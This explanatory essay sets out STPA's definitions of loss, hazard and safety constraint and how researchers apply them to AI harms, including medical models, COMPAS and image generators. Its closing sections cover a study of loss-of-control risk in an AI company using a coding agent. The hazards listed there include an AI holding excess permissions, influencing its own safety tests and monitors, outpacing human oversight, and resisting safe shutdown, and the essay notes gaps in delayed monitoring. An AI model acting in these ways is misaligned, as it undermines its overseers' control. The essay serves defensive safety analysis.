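# Losses, Hazards and Safety Constraints: How STPA's Definitions Are Used for AI Harms

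## What do loss, hazard and safety constraint mean in STPA?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for aircraft, cars, power plants and other systems in which people and software share control, and their *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the standard guide. Since about 2022, researchers who study the harms of AI systems have borrowed three of its terms. A loss is damage that people find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around the system are bad enough. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to stay out of that state, or to limit the damage once it is there. People often use "hazard", "harm" and "danger" interchangeably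 in everyday English, and much of the early work in an STPA analysis is keeping them apart.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

STPA is based on a theory of why accidents happen. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, named it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and contrasted it with an older theory in which accidents are chains of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit the people nearby. An engineer who thinks this way makes the parts more reliable or puts barriers between the links in the chain. This works for tanks, but Leveson objects that some accidents happen without any part failing.

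Her standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off when sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The legs shook as they unfolded on the way down, and the sensors sent the computer a brief signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander fell and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) marks each step before the fall as correct: the legs deployed as planned, the vibration stayed within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified.

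Engineers expected this noise from the legs, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, and that the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

A component failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hazard. For Leveson, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, which its requirements define. The lander's software met its requirements, so by this definition it did not fail. Leveson would agree that the requirements were bad, since she blames the design of the whole system, but more reliable legs, sensors or processors would not have saved the spacecraft. A part can also fail without creating danger. Old railway signals, for example, had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke.

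STAMP explains accidents by inadequate control, where the older view explained them by failure. Inadequate control means that something or someone should have kept the system within certain limits and did not. For the lander, the limit was how hard it could hit the planet. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include physical interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulations and a firm's culture. Component failures remain in the model as one of the things that must be controlled.

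STPA turns this theory into four steps. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by listing losses, hazards and safety constraints. They then model the control structure, a diagram of controllers and the processes they control. A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process and receives feedback from it, such as a pilot or an automatic brake unit. Third, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions by a controller that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Automatic braking, for example, is useful on landing but dangerous during take-off. Fourth, they write loss scenarios, which describe the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. In Thomas's analysis of the lander, the unsafe control action was the command to disable the thrusters in mid-air. The loss scenario is that the shaking legs caused the software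 to record a false landing, which led to that command.

The later steps depend heavily on the first because the list of hazards defines what "unsafe" means in "unsafe control action."

### From what people value to a list of losses

Leveson and Thomas write that a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". Their examples include death, injury, property damage, pollution, the loss of a mission or reputation, and leaks of sensitive information. The last clause of the definition adds any other loss that stakeholders will not accept. A loss therefore need not involve an injured person or a broken machine, and papers on AI have used that clause to add to the list.

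To list the losses, analysts first identify the stakeholders, who may be users, producers, customers or operators. The stakeholders then state their values and goals, and each value or goal becomes a loss. For example, people value human life, so one loss is loss of life, and an operator wants to generate electricity, so another is loss of power generation. Managers, regulators or customers may also specify the losses, and the stakeholders can rank them.

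The losses can be quite specific to the project. Leveson reproduces a list for a probe to an icy moon of an outer planet. One entry is that a future mission finds organisms that came from Earth and mistakes them for native life. This would be a disaster for the scientists, even though nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks.

A loss should not name a component or a particular cause, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not belong on the list of losses. Analysts should also write down what they have decided to leave out.

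### Why the hazard is not the loss

A hazard is a state of the system, so the analyst has to decide what the system is. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together as a whole towards a common goal, and they let the analyst choose its boundary. For engineering, they advise drawing the boundary around the parts that designers have some control over.

Their example is a nuclear power plant. Whether people die after an accident there depends on the release of radioactive material, on the direction of the wind and on whether a city lies nearby. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city. They can control the release. So the loss is loss of life, the hazard is the release, and the wind and the city belong to the environment. Leveson writes the relation as a formula:

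Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

STPA lists losses and hazards separately because a loss may depend on things that designers don't control, while a hazard must be something they can act on, since their job is to eliminate it or reduce its effects. For example, engineers can design a plant to prevent releases, but whether a release kills anyone also depends on the weather, which they can't control.

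The hazards in an analysis depend on where the system boundary is drawn. Leveson describes chemical plants that companies built far from any town, but people settled around them over the years because land was cheap or the jobs were close. The plant's designer treats that settlement as part of the environment. A government that draws the boundary more widely can control land use through zoning and provide for evacuation and medical treatment, so it has its own hazards to address. Leveson calls the choice of boundary arbitrary and holds that no set of hazards is right or wrong; it is only the set that stakeholders agree is important to avoid. A team can therefore draw its boundary narrowly and leave an awkward cause outside the analysis without breaking any rule. Leveson's answer is to study the larger sociotechnical system before its parts.

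### Three tests for a hazard

The full definition of a hazard is a "system state or set of conditions" that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas draw three tests from this definition.

A hazard must be a state of the system as a whole. This rules out things in the environment, such as a mountain in an aircraft's path (the hazard is flying too close to it). It also rules out "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard. Analysts who begin with broken parts tend to miss other causes. In 2012 a Tupolev landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. This kept the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, from deploying. The pilots expected them to deploy, applied high engine power to stop sooner, and accelerated into a highway embankment. A search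 that started from "brake failure" could easily have missed this case. One of the Handbook's hazards, "Aircraft leaves designated taxiway, runway, or apron on ground", covers it whatever the cause.

There must also be at least one worst-case environment, however unlikely, in which the hazard leads to a loss. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from everyone, the release was still a hazard. Leveson and Thomas state that STPA is a worst-case method and does not depend on which case is more probable. The list of hazards therefore does not show how often any hazard or loss will occur.

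Finally, a hazard must be a state that people want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" passes the other two tests, since an aircraft in the air can crash if conditions are bad enough, but it isn't a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Leveson had already made this argument against the common definition of a hazard as anything that "has the potential to do harm". Almost every state of a system has that potential, so the definition doesn't help designers. Leveson instead limits hazards to states the system should never be in. In air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft being too close together, not just being in the air. Some of the AI papers loosen this requirement.

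The description of a hazard should not contain the words "unsafe", "unintended" or "accidental". The list of hazards defines what "unsafe" means for the system, so an entry such as "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular. The analyst has to name the actual condition, such as the aircraft being out of control or too close to another aircraft. Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this stage and leaving the detail for later.

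The published examples do not always meet this standard. In Leveson's book, one hazard for air traffic control is an aircraft entering an "unsafe atmospheric region", though she explains elsewhere that this means icing, wind shear and thunderstorms. For a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat tiles, damage to the robot is listed as both an accident and a hazard. In the Handbook, "loss of mission" is a loss and a drone that "does not complete surveillance mission" is a hazard, which is nearly the same thing. These look like slips, but the distinction between hazard and loss is clearest when a state causes damage only in combination with something in the outside world, such as the wind or a second aircraft. It is harder to draw when people value the system's own output, because a failure in that output is already close to being the loss.

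### From hazard to constraint

Once the hazards are on paper, the safety constraints follow almost mechanically. Leveson and Thomas call them system-level constraints: conditions or behaviours that the system must satisfy to prevent hazards, and so in the end to prevent losses. To get one, the analyst inverts the hazard. Both have a template:

- A hazard names the system, the condition that makes it unsafe, and the losses that could follow.
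- A safety constraint names the same system, the condition that must hold instead, and the hazards it guards against.

Aircraft separation shows the whole path. The two constraints are in slightly altered wording.

| Item | Wording | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Loss of life or injury to people | What stakeholders value |
| Hazard H-1 | Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight | L-1, and also damage to the aircraft, loss of mission and loss of customer satisfaction |
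| Constraint SC-1 | Aircraft must keep at least the minimum separation from each other and from objects | H-1 |
| Constraint SC-3 | If aircraft violate minimum separation, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision | H-1 |

Unlike SC-1, SC-3 follows the template "if the hazard occurs, then" plus whatever will prevent or minimise a loss. This form makes sense only because the hazard and the loss are separate. Two aircraft that have come too close have not yet collided, and there may still be time to act. A chemical plant needs the same kind of constraint after a release, when someone must detect the gas and respond.

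Neither form should name a solution. SC-3 does not require a collision avoidance system, because choosing one device this early could hide a better option. Leveson and Thomas add detail later by deriving sub-hazards. For the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground, one sub-hazard is insufficient deceleration. The resulting constraint is that the aircraft must slow down at a stated rate within a stated number of seconds after landing. They leave both numbers for the engineers to fill in.

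Analysts use the links in the right-hand column throughout the analysis. They trace each unsafe control action to a hazard, and each hazard to one or more losses, so they can rank their findings by the losses that could result. A single constraint may guard against several hazards, and a single hazard may need several constraints. The links also help check the first step. If an important unsafe control action traces to no hazard on the list, the list is probably missing one, and the analysts add it.

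Inverting a hazard to get a safety constraint is easy, but satisfying all the constraints together may not be. In Leveson's example, automatic train doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Both constraints come from real hazards, and they conflict. STPA helps designers find the conflict early, while they still have design choices, but they have to resolve it themselves.

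### "Accident" in the older wording

*Engineering a Safer World* uses slightly different terms. (Its copyright date is 2011, though many later writers, including Leveson and Thomas, date it 2012.) In the book, a hazard leads to "an accident (loss)", and an accident is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. STPA itself has only two main steps there, which correspond roughly to the third and fourth steps of the 2018 version. Defining accidents and hazards comes before those steps, as groundwork for any safety effort.

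Leveson and Thomas explain that they changed the word "accident" to "loss" to avoid confusion, because some industries speak of accidents and others of mishaps or adverse events. Other teaching material supports this explanation. In the undated slides *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas asks for "system losses" but labels the answers A-1 and A-2, after the older word. Leveson (2019) writes "Accident = Mishap = Loss" in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*.

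The 2018 definition drops the word "unplanned" and requires only that stakeholders find the result unacceptable, so damage that somebody foresaw and went ahead with can count as a loss. The omission may not have been deliberate, since Leveson's 2019 slides still use "undesired and unplanned". But the 2018 wording is more useful for harms that come from a system working as its owners intended.

The definition of a hazard hardly changed. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the 2011 version when he urged AI researchers to look for hazards at the level of the system rather than the component. His example is crime-prediction software. A fairness measure applied to the model cannot stop police from making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests may then become training data for the next model. He would therefore draw the system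 boundary to include where the data come from and how officers use the tool.

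## Which AI harms are treated as losses, and who decides?

Dobbe's case about crime-prediction software depends on someone counting over-policing as a loss. STPA leaves that decision to the stakeholders. An AI company using STPA would first have to identify its stakeholders, and the people who would do that work have mixed feelings about it.

### What practitioners made of starting from harms

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: eleven as researchers, nine as analysts or advisers, eight as managers and two as engineers. The interviewer explained STPA for about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed it with them for about ten. The interviews also covered Failure Mode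 and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method that starts from the ways a part or a step can fail. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so their views are first impressions, and they come mostly from North Americans at large technology firms.

Many participants liked that STPA starts from stakeholders, values and losses. One product manager called this "much more user oriented at the beginning". The same manager had said that sociologists think about harm while engineers often think about failure. By starting with a list of losses, STPA puts the sociologists' concern first.

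The social scientists and ethicists were more cautious. They said this step needs a thorough analysis of values and some guidance on norms, and STPA supplies neither. Participants also wondered how the method would cope with a language model or an image generator, which has no single use and so no obvious set of people it might harm. Participants defined risk differently too. Some meant harm to users and society, some meant violations of human rights, and some meant breaches of their company's published AI principles. These definitions lead to different lists of harms. A team that works from its employer's principles, for instance, will tend to list the harms the employer has already promised to avoid.

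Most of the obstacles they described were within the companies. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one ethics analyst said that the teams "just want to launch". A product manager thought STPA was so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Several people wanted evidence that STPA worked before they would try it.

Participants also worried about who would be included in the analysis. One ethicist feared that the team was imposing "an American lens" on products that people use all over the world. Finding outsiders with the right knowledge and briefing them takes time that teams don't have. While discussing FMEA, participants asked how far they should protect the company's interests when these differ from those of users or society. The same question arises in STPA, where the company and its users are both stakeholders.

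### Three classes of loss

Rismani and colleagues concluded that analysts needed guidance on which stakeholders, values and losses to consider. Two of them, Rismani and Moon, have since tried to provide it with Dobbe. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems and presents a guideline based on that experience, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

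The first system is a linear regression model from the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second, from Canada, is a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error) that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human involvement. In the third, artists use text-to-image models to draw storyboards for videos.

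Rismani did the analyses and the other two reviewed them. The information she had for each varied a good deal. For the sepsis model, she had one preliminary meeting with a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin agent, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and people who develop the models.

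The analyses produced three classes of loss. Safety-critical losses, the traditional kind, are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when the system does not perform as people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
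|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of premature babies | Time; the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

Half of the storyboarding losses are sociotechnical, compared with a quarter for each medical system. Image generators may cause more harm of this kind, but storyboarding is also the only case in which the paper reports interviews with the system's users. It does not mention asking parents what they feared from the sepsis model. The table also doesn't always identify who bears a loss. It lists damage to the physician's reputation, but for the image generator it lists damage to creativity and reputation without specifying whose.

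To find sociotechnical losses, PHASE sends analysts to a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), of which Rismani and Moon are co-authors. It has five categories:

- representational harms, such as images that demean a social group
- allocative harms, such as an unfair refusal of a job or a loan
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some people than for others
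- interpersonal harms, such as violations of privacy
- social system harms, which affect society at large, for example through misinformation

Under the guideline, analysts should also return to the stakeholders' values and check the regulations. A ready-made taxonomy is useful to an engineer who has never thought about representational harm, and it partly makes up for a narrow team. But it can't show which of these harms matter to the people a particular system affects.

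### When stakeholders disagree

The *STPA Handbook* counts a result as a loss if it is "unacceptable to the stakeholders", so somebody with a stake has to object. In PHASE, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon write that a loss occurs when a stakeholder's value is "disregarded or violated", which lets an analyst record a loss on behalf of people who never hear about it. This is an advantage for AI harms, since people often don't know that an algorithm has affected them. For example, a hospital that trains a model on babies' records without asking the parents has disregarded the parents' privacy, even if no record leaks and no parent ever finds out.

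"Disregarded" sets no threshold for what counts as a loss. Image platforms use filters to block harmful prompts and pictures. A strict filter also blocks harmless pictures, which frustrates artists, and a loose one lets through pictures that demean people. Every setting disregards somebody's values and therefore counts as a loss, so designers can't use the word to identify what they must prevent. "Unacceptable" does set a threshold, but the Handbook is vague about who decides it. The definition refers to "the stakeholders", but a tip on the next page allows any loss that is unacceptable to "any stakeholder", so a single objector could add a loss to the list.

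In practice, PHASE is closer to the Handbook than its definition suggests. The guideline acknowledges that not every loss of value is a problem and recommends a final list of four to six losses, with a maximum of ten, so someone has to decide which to drop. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say that writing the list requires consensus among stakeholders, but they don't explain how to reach it or what to do if stakeholders can't agree. They argue that a written list at least lets people challenge omissions, but this is true only if the people with reason to challenge the list can see it. They accept that analysts' values affect the result and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

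A definition of loss that keeps the word "unacceptable" can still overlook harm to the people affected. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) define losses as states that stakeholders find unacceptable, and they try out their approach to AI ethics on software that shortlists job applicants. Each of their eight example losses for transparency is a lack of documents, communication, explanations or checks on explanations. Of their seven stakeholder groups, "AI users" are the people who rely on the software to make decisions, here recruiters. A rejected applicant fits best under "Visitors/General public", which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of how stakeholders depend on one another. A company could address all eight losses without asking how a missing explanation harms the applicant.

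### A company's reputation beside a life

The sepsis table lists a physician's reputation alongside babies' lives. The contrast is starker in the PHASE guideline's worked example on COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The first loss in that example is Northpointe's reputation, followed by justice, the judge's credibility and privacy.

Listing a company's losses alongside harms to people did not start with AI. Aviation slides from 2018 hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, list death or serious injury together with reduced profit from damage to an airline's reputation. Stakeholders can rank the losses, so listing them together does not make them equal. Including the company's interests may even help, since a manager who won't fund work on justice might fund work to avoid a scandal.

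A company's ranking of losses can give low priority to harms to other people. In the COMPAS example, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon link the absence of some racial groups from the training data to the loss of justice and of the judge's credibility, but not to the loss of Northpointe's reputation. (This is odd, because a 2016 ProPublica investigation into racial bias made COMPAS notorious.) If Northpointe ranked its own reputation first, this gap in the data would come near the bottom of its priorities. STPA doesn't prevent a company from choosing such a ranking, but it does record it, so an outsider who obtained the analysis could object.

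### Working back from an overdose

A list of losses can also show that a system has the wrong objective. Every US state runs a programme to monitor prescriptions of opioids and other drugs that people may misuse. In most states, doctors and pharmacists must consult a patient's risk score, calculated by a machine learning model, when they write or fill certain prescriptions. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to a score of this kind.

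Their team consisted of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, with no doctor, pharmacist or patient listed. They had no direct access to a scoring system or its data. They worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal references and training documents, and from research that had rebuilt similar models.

They began with more than thirty possible losses, ranging from a patient's death to a doctor's higher insurance premiums. They then merged these into five:

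- death, injury or disability
- unequal benefits and harms
- social or economic injury
- worse healthcare
- pressure towards crime or unsafe treatment

The short list made the later steps manageable but left out some detail. It grouped damage to a reputation, a career, a family or someone's privacy under "social or economic injury", so readers who trace a hazard to that entry can no longer tell what was lost or who lost it.

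The programmes' stated aims are to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses. According to Jatho and colleagues, the score is meant to minimise drug diversion, defined as illegal distribution, abuse, or any use the prescriber did not intend. This saves lives only if less diversion leads to fewer deaths. An analyst who starts from a patient's death has to ask how the score could contribute to it. A high score could plausibly lead a doctor to refuse treatment, and the patient, still in pain, could then buy drugs illegally with nobody checking the dose. Someone who judged the score only by its effect on diversion might count the refusal as a success.

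Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while the overdose death rate rose. This is a correlation, and Jatho and colleagues conclude only that the score could have the opposite of its intended effect.

Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already identified the mismatch. They claim that STPA revealed it in the first steps of the analysis, whereas the earlier work took substantial effort. But they had read research on these scores before they started, so the case doesn't show that a team without that knowledge would have found the mismatch as quickly. They also had to infer the target as outsiders. They mention that state manuals describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which sounds closer to the stated aim than to diversion.

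The list of losses is better supported when applied to the score's errors. Jatho and colleagues cite tests of a similar model in which only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were true positives. If overdoses are the only loss, the other 89% are harmless false alarms, but many of them may count as losses if the list also includes untreated pain and abandonment by doctors.

In a second case, on facial recognition in criminal investigations, the team included both individual and societal losses in the same analysis. It classed missing out on a job after a wrongful arrest as an individual loss, and a surveillance state as a societal one.

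### A list from the developer's side

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, made the opposite choice. In this June 2026 study they applied STPA and two related methods to an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The company is generic. They reconstructed it from developers' public documents, regulation and research on AI control, and filled the gaps with assumptions. They drew the system boundary around the company and took its stakeholders to be "frontier AI developers and company executives". The six losses are:

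- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity in following the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- the company's reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or code

The study concentrates on the first and the last. None of the six losses is a death or any other harm to people outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues left these out deliberately. They admit that the list "appears to understate the stakes", but they treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, which the company affects through its outputs. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society faces the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to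 produce actionable requirements. They therefore put loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure, or over the planet, on society's list.

This does make the analysis more precise. Every loss has an owner, the company that runs the system, whereas the "loss of creativity" in PHASE has none. The company can tell whether code has leaked or whether its engineers can still shut down an agent, but it can't easily tell whether a stolen model later helped to kill someone.

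But the system boundary does not require the omission, because it limits only the hazards. The nuclear engineers could therefore list deaths in a city outside their plant. Jatho and colleagues likewise say of their own cases that modelling a loss beyond the boundary can lead to new requirements for the system inside it. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept their boundary and added "loss of life" as a seventh entry. Their definition of loss of control refers to "serious organisational or societal harms", but they list only the organisational ones and give no separate list for society.

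The omission may not cause analysts to miss many hazards. An agent with more permissions than it needs is a problem for the company and for everyone else, so analysts would probably find it with either list. The omission is likely to affect priorities more. Under these six losses, a death outside the company counts only if the company also loses money, reputation, legal standing or something else on its list. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because the public record has no data on how often failures happen or how severe they are. They leave the ranking to whoever applies the method inside a particular developer, and that team would start from a list that leaves out what people outside the company stand to lose.

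## What counts as a hazardous state of an AI system?

After listing the losses, analysts look for hazards, the system states that lead to them. The *STPA Handbook* says a hazard must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst case, and be something people want to prevent. Researchers who apply STPA to AI cite the *Handbook*, but some also use looser wording, and many of the hazards they list would fail at least one of these tests.

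### "Could" and "will"

Rismani and colleagues define a hazard twice in their paper on PHASE, the version of STPA for AI systems. In the main text, they define it as a state or condition that "could be a potential source of harm". In the appendix, which contains the guideline, they repeat the Handbook's definition, including the worst-case environment. Jatho and colleagues, who studied opioid risk scores, write that a hazard "could lead to a defined loss". In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) restate all three of the Handbook's tests for a drone that learns to fly by trial and error, though they also use "could" in the introduction.

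Defining a hazard with the word "could" comes close to the common definition that Leveson rejected because it covers almost everything. Under that wording, an artificial pancreas is hazardous whenever it contains insulin. The word also makes it easy for an analyst to leave out a harm as too unlikely to matter. Under the Handbook's definition, the analyst has to imagine the worst case before ruling anything out.

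PHASE's analysis of the sepsis warning for premature babies leaves out a link between a hazard and a loss. It links a training dataset that is "unbalanced across relevant labels" to the death of a baby, but it links a dataset that is too small only to lost time and lower quality. Perhaps the analyst assumed that a team with too little data would notice and wouldn't train a model. In the worst case, nobody notices, the model misses an infection, and a doctor who trusts it waits too long to treat the baby.

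The researchers don't report checking their lists against the three tests, so the verdicts here and below are not theirs. Stating the tests doesn't guarantee a good list. One hazard for the drone is that it comes too close to an obstacle. This passes the tests because the drone may avoid a collision in still air but not in a gust of wind, and it never needs to be that close. Another hazard is that the drone "fails to reach target destination". This nearly repeats "loss of mission objective" from the list of losses, as happens in the Handbook's own drone example.

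### What developers can control

Rismani and colleagues draw boundaries around the processes of developing and using an AI system rather than around the model, which would be the obvious choice. They follow the Handbook's advice to include what designers can partly control. The people consulted said they could see or control little of what a model learns internally. Developers do, however, choose the data, the training method, the evaluations and how a product presents its results.

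Each of the three case studies has three boundaries. For the insulin system, one boundary surrounds the device in operation, where the learning agent sets the dose. For image generators, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, because people can use a generator for almost anything. They instead drew the boundary around making and sharing a particular output, such as a storyboard. People have some control over this process through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

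This choice produces hazards that somebody can act on. A data team can check whether a training dataset still contains patients' names, but checking whether a model has memorised them is much harder. The guideline also tells analysts to consider, when choosing a boundary, how much information they have. This is practical, but it lets a company make a stage of development less likely to be analysed by disclosing little about it.

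A narrow boundary can also lead to a normal state of the system being listed as a hazard. For the design of the insulin model, PHASE lists the model giving too large a dose in simulation as a hazard and links it to the patient's death. But a program that learns by trial and error has to try wrong doses, and developers use a simulator so that it can do so harmlessly. The system has to be in this state to do its job, just as an aircraft has to be in flight. The hazard for this process is closer to "a model approved for patients still overdoses in simulation".

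### The judge who misuses a prediction

In the guideline's COMPAS example, about Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending, Rismani and colleagues draw three boundaries and list eight hazards, shortened here:

| Boundary | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Use by a judge | The judge does not understand the prediction | Justice; judge's credibility |
| Use by a judge | The judge misuses the prediction | Justice; judge's credibility |
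| Use by a judge | The judge misuses the system | None given |
| Data curation | The data are not properly anonymised | Northpointe's reputation; privacy |
| Data curation | The data are of low quality | Northpointe's reputation; justice |
| Data curation | The data do not cover some racial groups | Justice; judge's credibility |
| Model development | The model cannot predict reoffending accurately | Northpointe's reputation; justice; judge's credibility |
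| Model development | The developers do not understand how the model makes predictions | Northpointe's reputation; justice |

The entry on anonymised data meets the criteria for a hazard. It describes a state of the curation process that the team can avoid and that causes harm if an outsider gets hold of the data.

"The judge misuses the prediction" fails the first test. The judge is a controller inside the system, so misuse by the judge is an unsafe control action, which belongs in the third step of STPA. In that step, the example gives "the judge enters incorrect information" as an unsafe control action and traces it to the hazard "the judge misuses the system". But entering incorrect information is a way of misusing the system, so the analyst learns nothing from the link. "Misuses" also has the same fault as "unsafe", because it doesn't specify which uses are wrong.

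A better statement of the hazard would describe the court and its software together: "The court is relying on a risk score that rests on false information or is unreliable for this kind of defendant or decision." In the worst case, nobody challenges the score and the defendant spends years in prison without good reason. But somebody could still correct the score before the judge rules.

The new wording also covers more causes. An analyst who begins with the judge's misuse of the score will probably recommend training for judges. Training wouldn't help a defendant whose judge used the score as instructed, if the data behind the score left out people of the defendant's race.

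### An overdose that has not yet done harm

The gap between hazard and loss is clearer in the insulin case. One hazard is that the artificial pancreas gives the patient more insulin than they need at that moment, and the other is that it gives too little. Excess insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. A patient who notices in time can eat something sugary, but one who is asleep and alone may not wake up. The excess dose is a state of the system, while the patient sleeping and not eating is the worst-case environment.

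Rismani and colleagues trace this hazard to causes that include a badly designed reward (the score the agent learns to maximise), a faulty glucose monitor and a damaged tube. The description of the hazard doesn't mention machine learning, which is an advantage because a search that began with the ways a learning agent can go wrong might have missed the damaged tube.

### When the image is the harm

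Suppose an image generator produces a picture that demeans an ethnic group. It's less obvious here that anything else has to happen before there is a loss.

The argument against a gap between hazard and loss is that the person who typed the prompt sees the picture at once. If they belong to the group it demeans, they are insulted without any bad luck. PHASE's definition of a loss makes the gap smaller still, because it requires only that someone's value is "disregarded or violated". On that definition, the loss arguably occurs when the generator makes the picture, even if nobody looks at it.

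On the other hand, a picture insults no one until someone sees it. A filter may block it before it reaches the user, or an artist may discard it before publishing the storyboard. More importantly, the analyst can define the hazard as an earlier state of the system: "The generator is open to the public while ordinary prompts produce demeaning pictures." This state can last for months, and it does harm when someone types such a prompt. The users and their prompts are part of the environment.

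The earlier hazard is the better choice because the company can find and fix it before the next user arrives. This choice works less well for harms that build up over many outputs. If an image generator nearly always draws engineers as men, no single picture may demean anyone, but millions of them may strengthen a stereotype. The damage grows along with the skewed output, so it is hard to name a point at which the hazard is present but the loss has not begun.

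### Failures and hazards in the same tool

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to text-to-image tools at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with filters, and an artist's use of the product. FMEA is the older method and starts from failures. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to set priorities. STPA has no equivalent score.

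FMEA yielded 47 failure modes and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions, though neither list was meant to be complete. The findings overlapped a good deal. For example, both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups might then be unable to get the pictures they wanted.

In STPA, the hazard is a training dataset "that is not diverse in representation". FMEA treats this as a failure of the filter, but in STPA a filter failure is only one possible cause. Another, which the STPA analysis found and the FMEA analysis did not, is that the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them to the product team too late. The dataset can then be hazardous even if every filter works as specified.

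This doesn't show that STPA finds more in general. The same researcher led both analyses, using the same interviews and workshops, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. The FMEA for the data stage also listed only filtering steps. If it had included "agree the requirements" as a step, it might have found the delay too.

The comparison does help identify failures that analysts have listed as hazards. One of PHASE's hazards for the sepsis system is a model or output that "does not meet performance requirements". This is almost the definition of a failure, and it misses accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software met its requirements. Rismani and colleagues themselves describe such a case, in which an audit finds the sepsis model acceptable but a clinician trusts it too much or misreads an alert. A hazard such as "a baby with sepsis is going untreated" would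 cover both the bad model and the misread alert.

### Eight hazards inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA for their study of a company that uses a coding agent on its own software, partly because it is less suited to risks that come from parts interacting. Their eight hazards, in slightly simpler words, are:

- H-1: The AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- H-2: The company integrates the AI's output without effective independent checks.
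- H-3: Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before a person sees it.
- H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- H-5: The AI system has a task beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
- H-6: The AI works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene.
- H-7: The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge its safety.
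- H-8: Other systems depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback.

These hazards meet the first test better than the COMPAS list does. H-1, for example, describes how the company has set up the agent, not an engineer's mistake or a faulty part. The extra permissions do no damage until the agent uses them badly.

The third test is harder to apply. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, AI monitors review most of the agent's work after a session ends, and other AI systems filter the monitors' reports. A small team then looks at tens of cases a week, with a delay of around 30 minutes. That company is always in H-3 and probably in H-6 much of the time.

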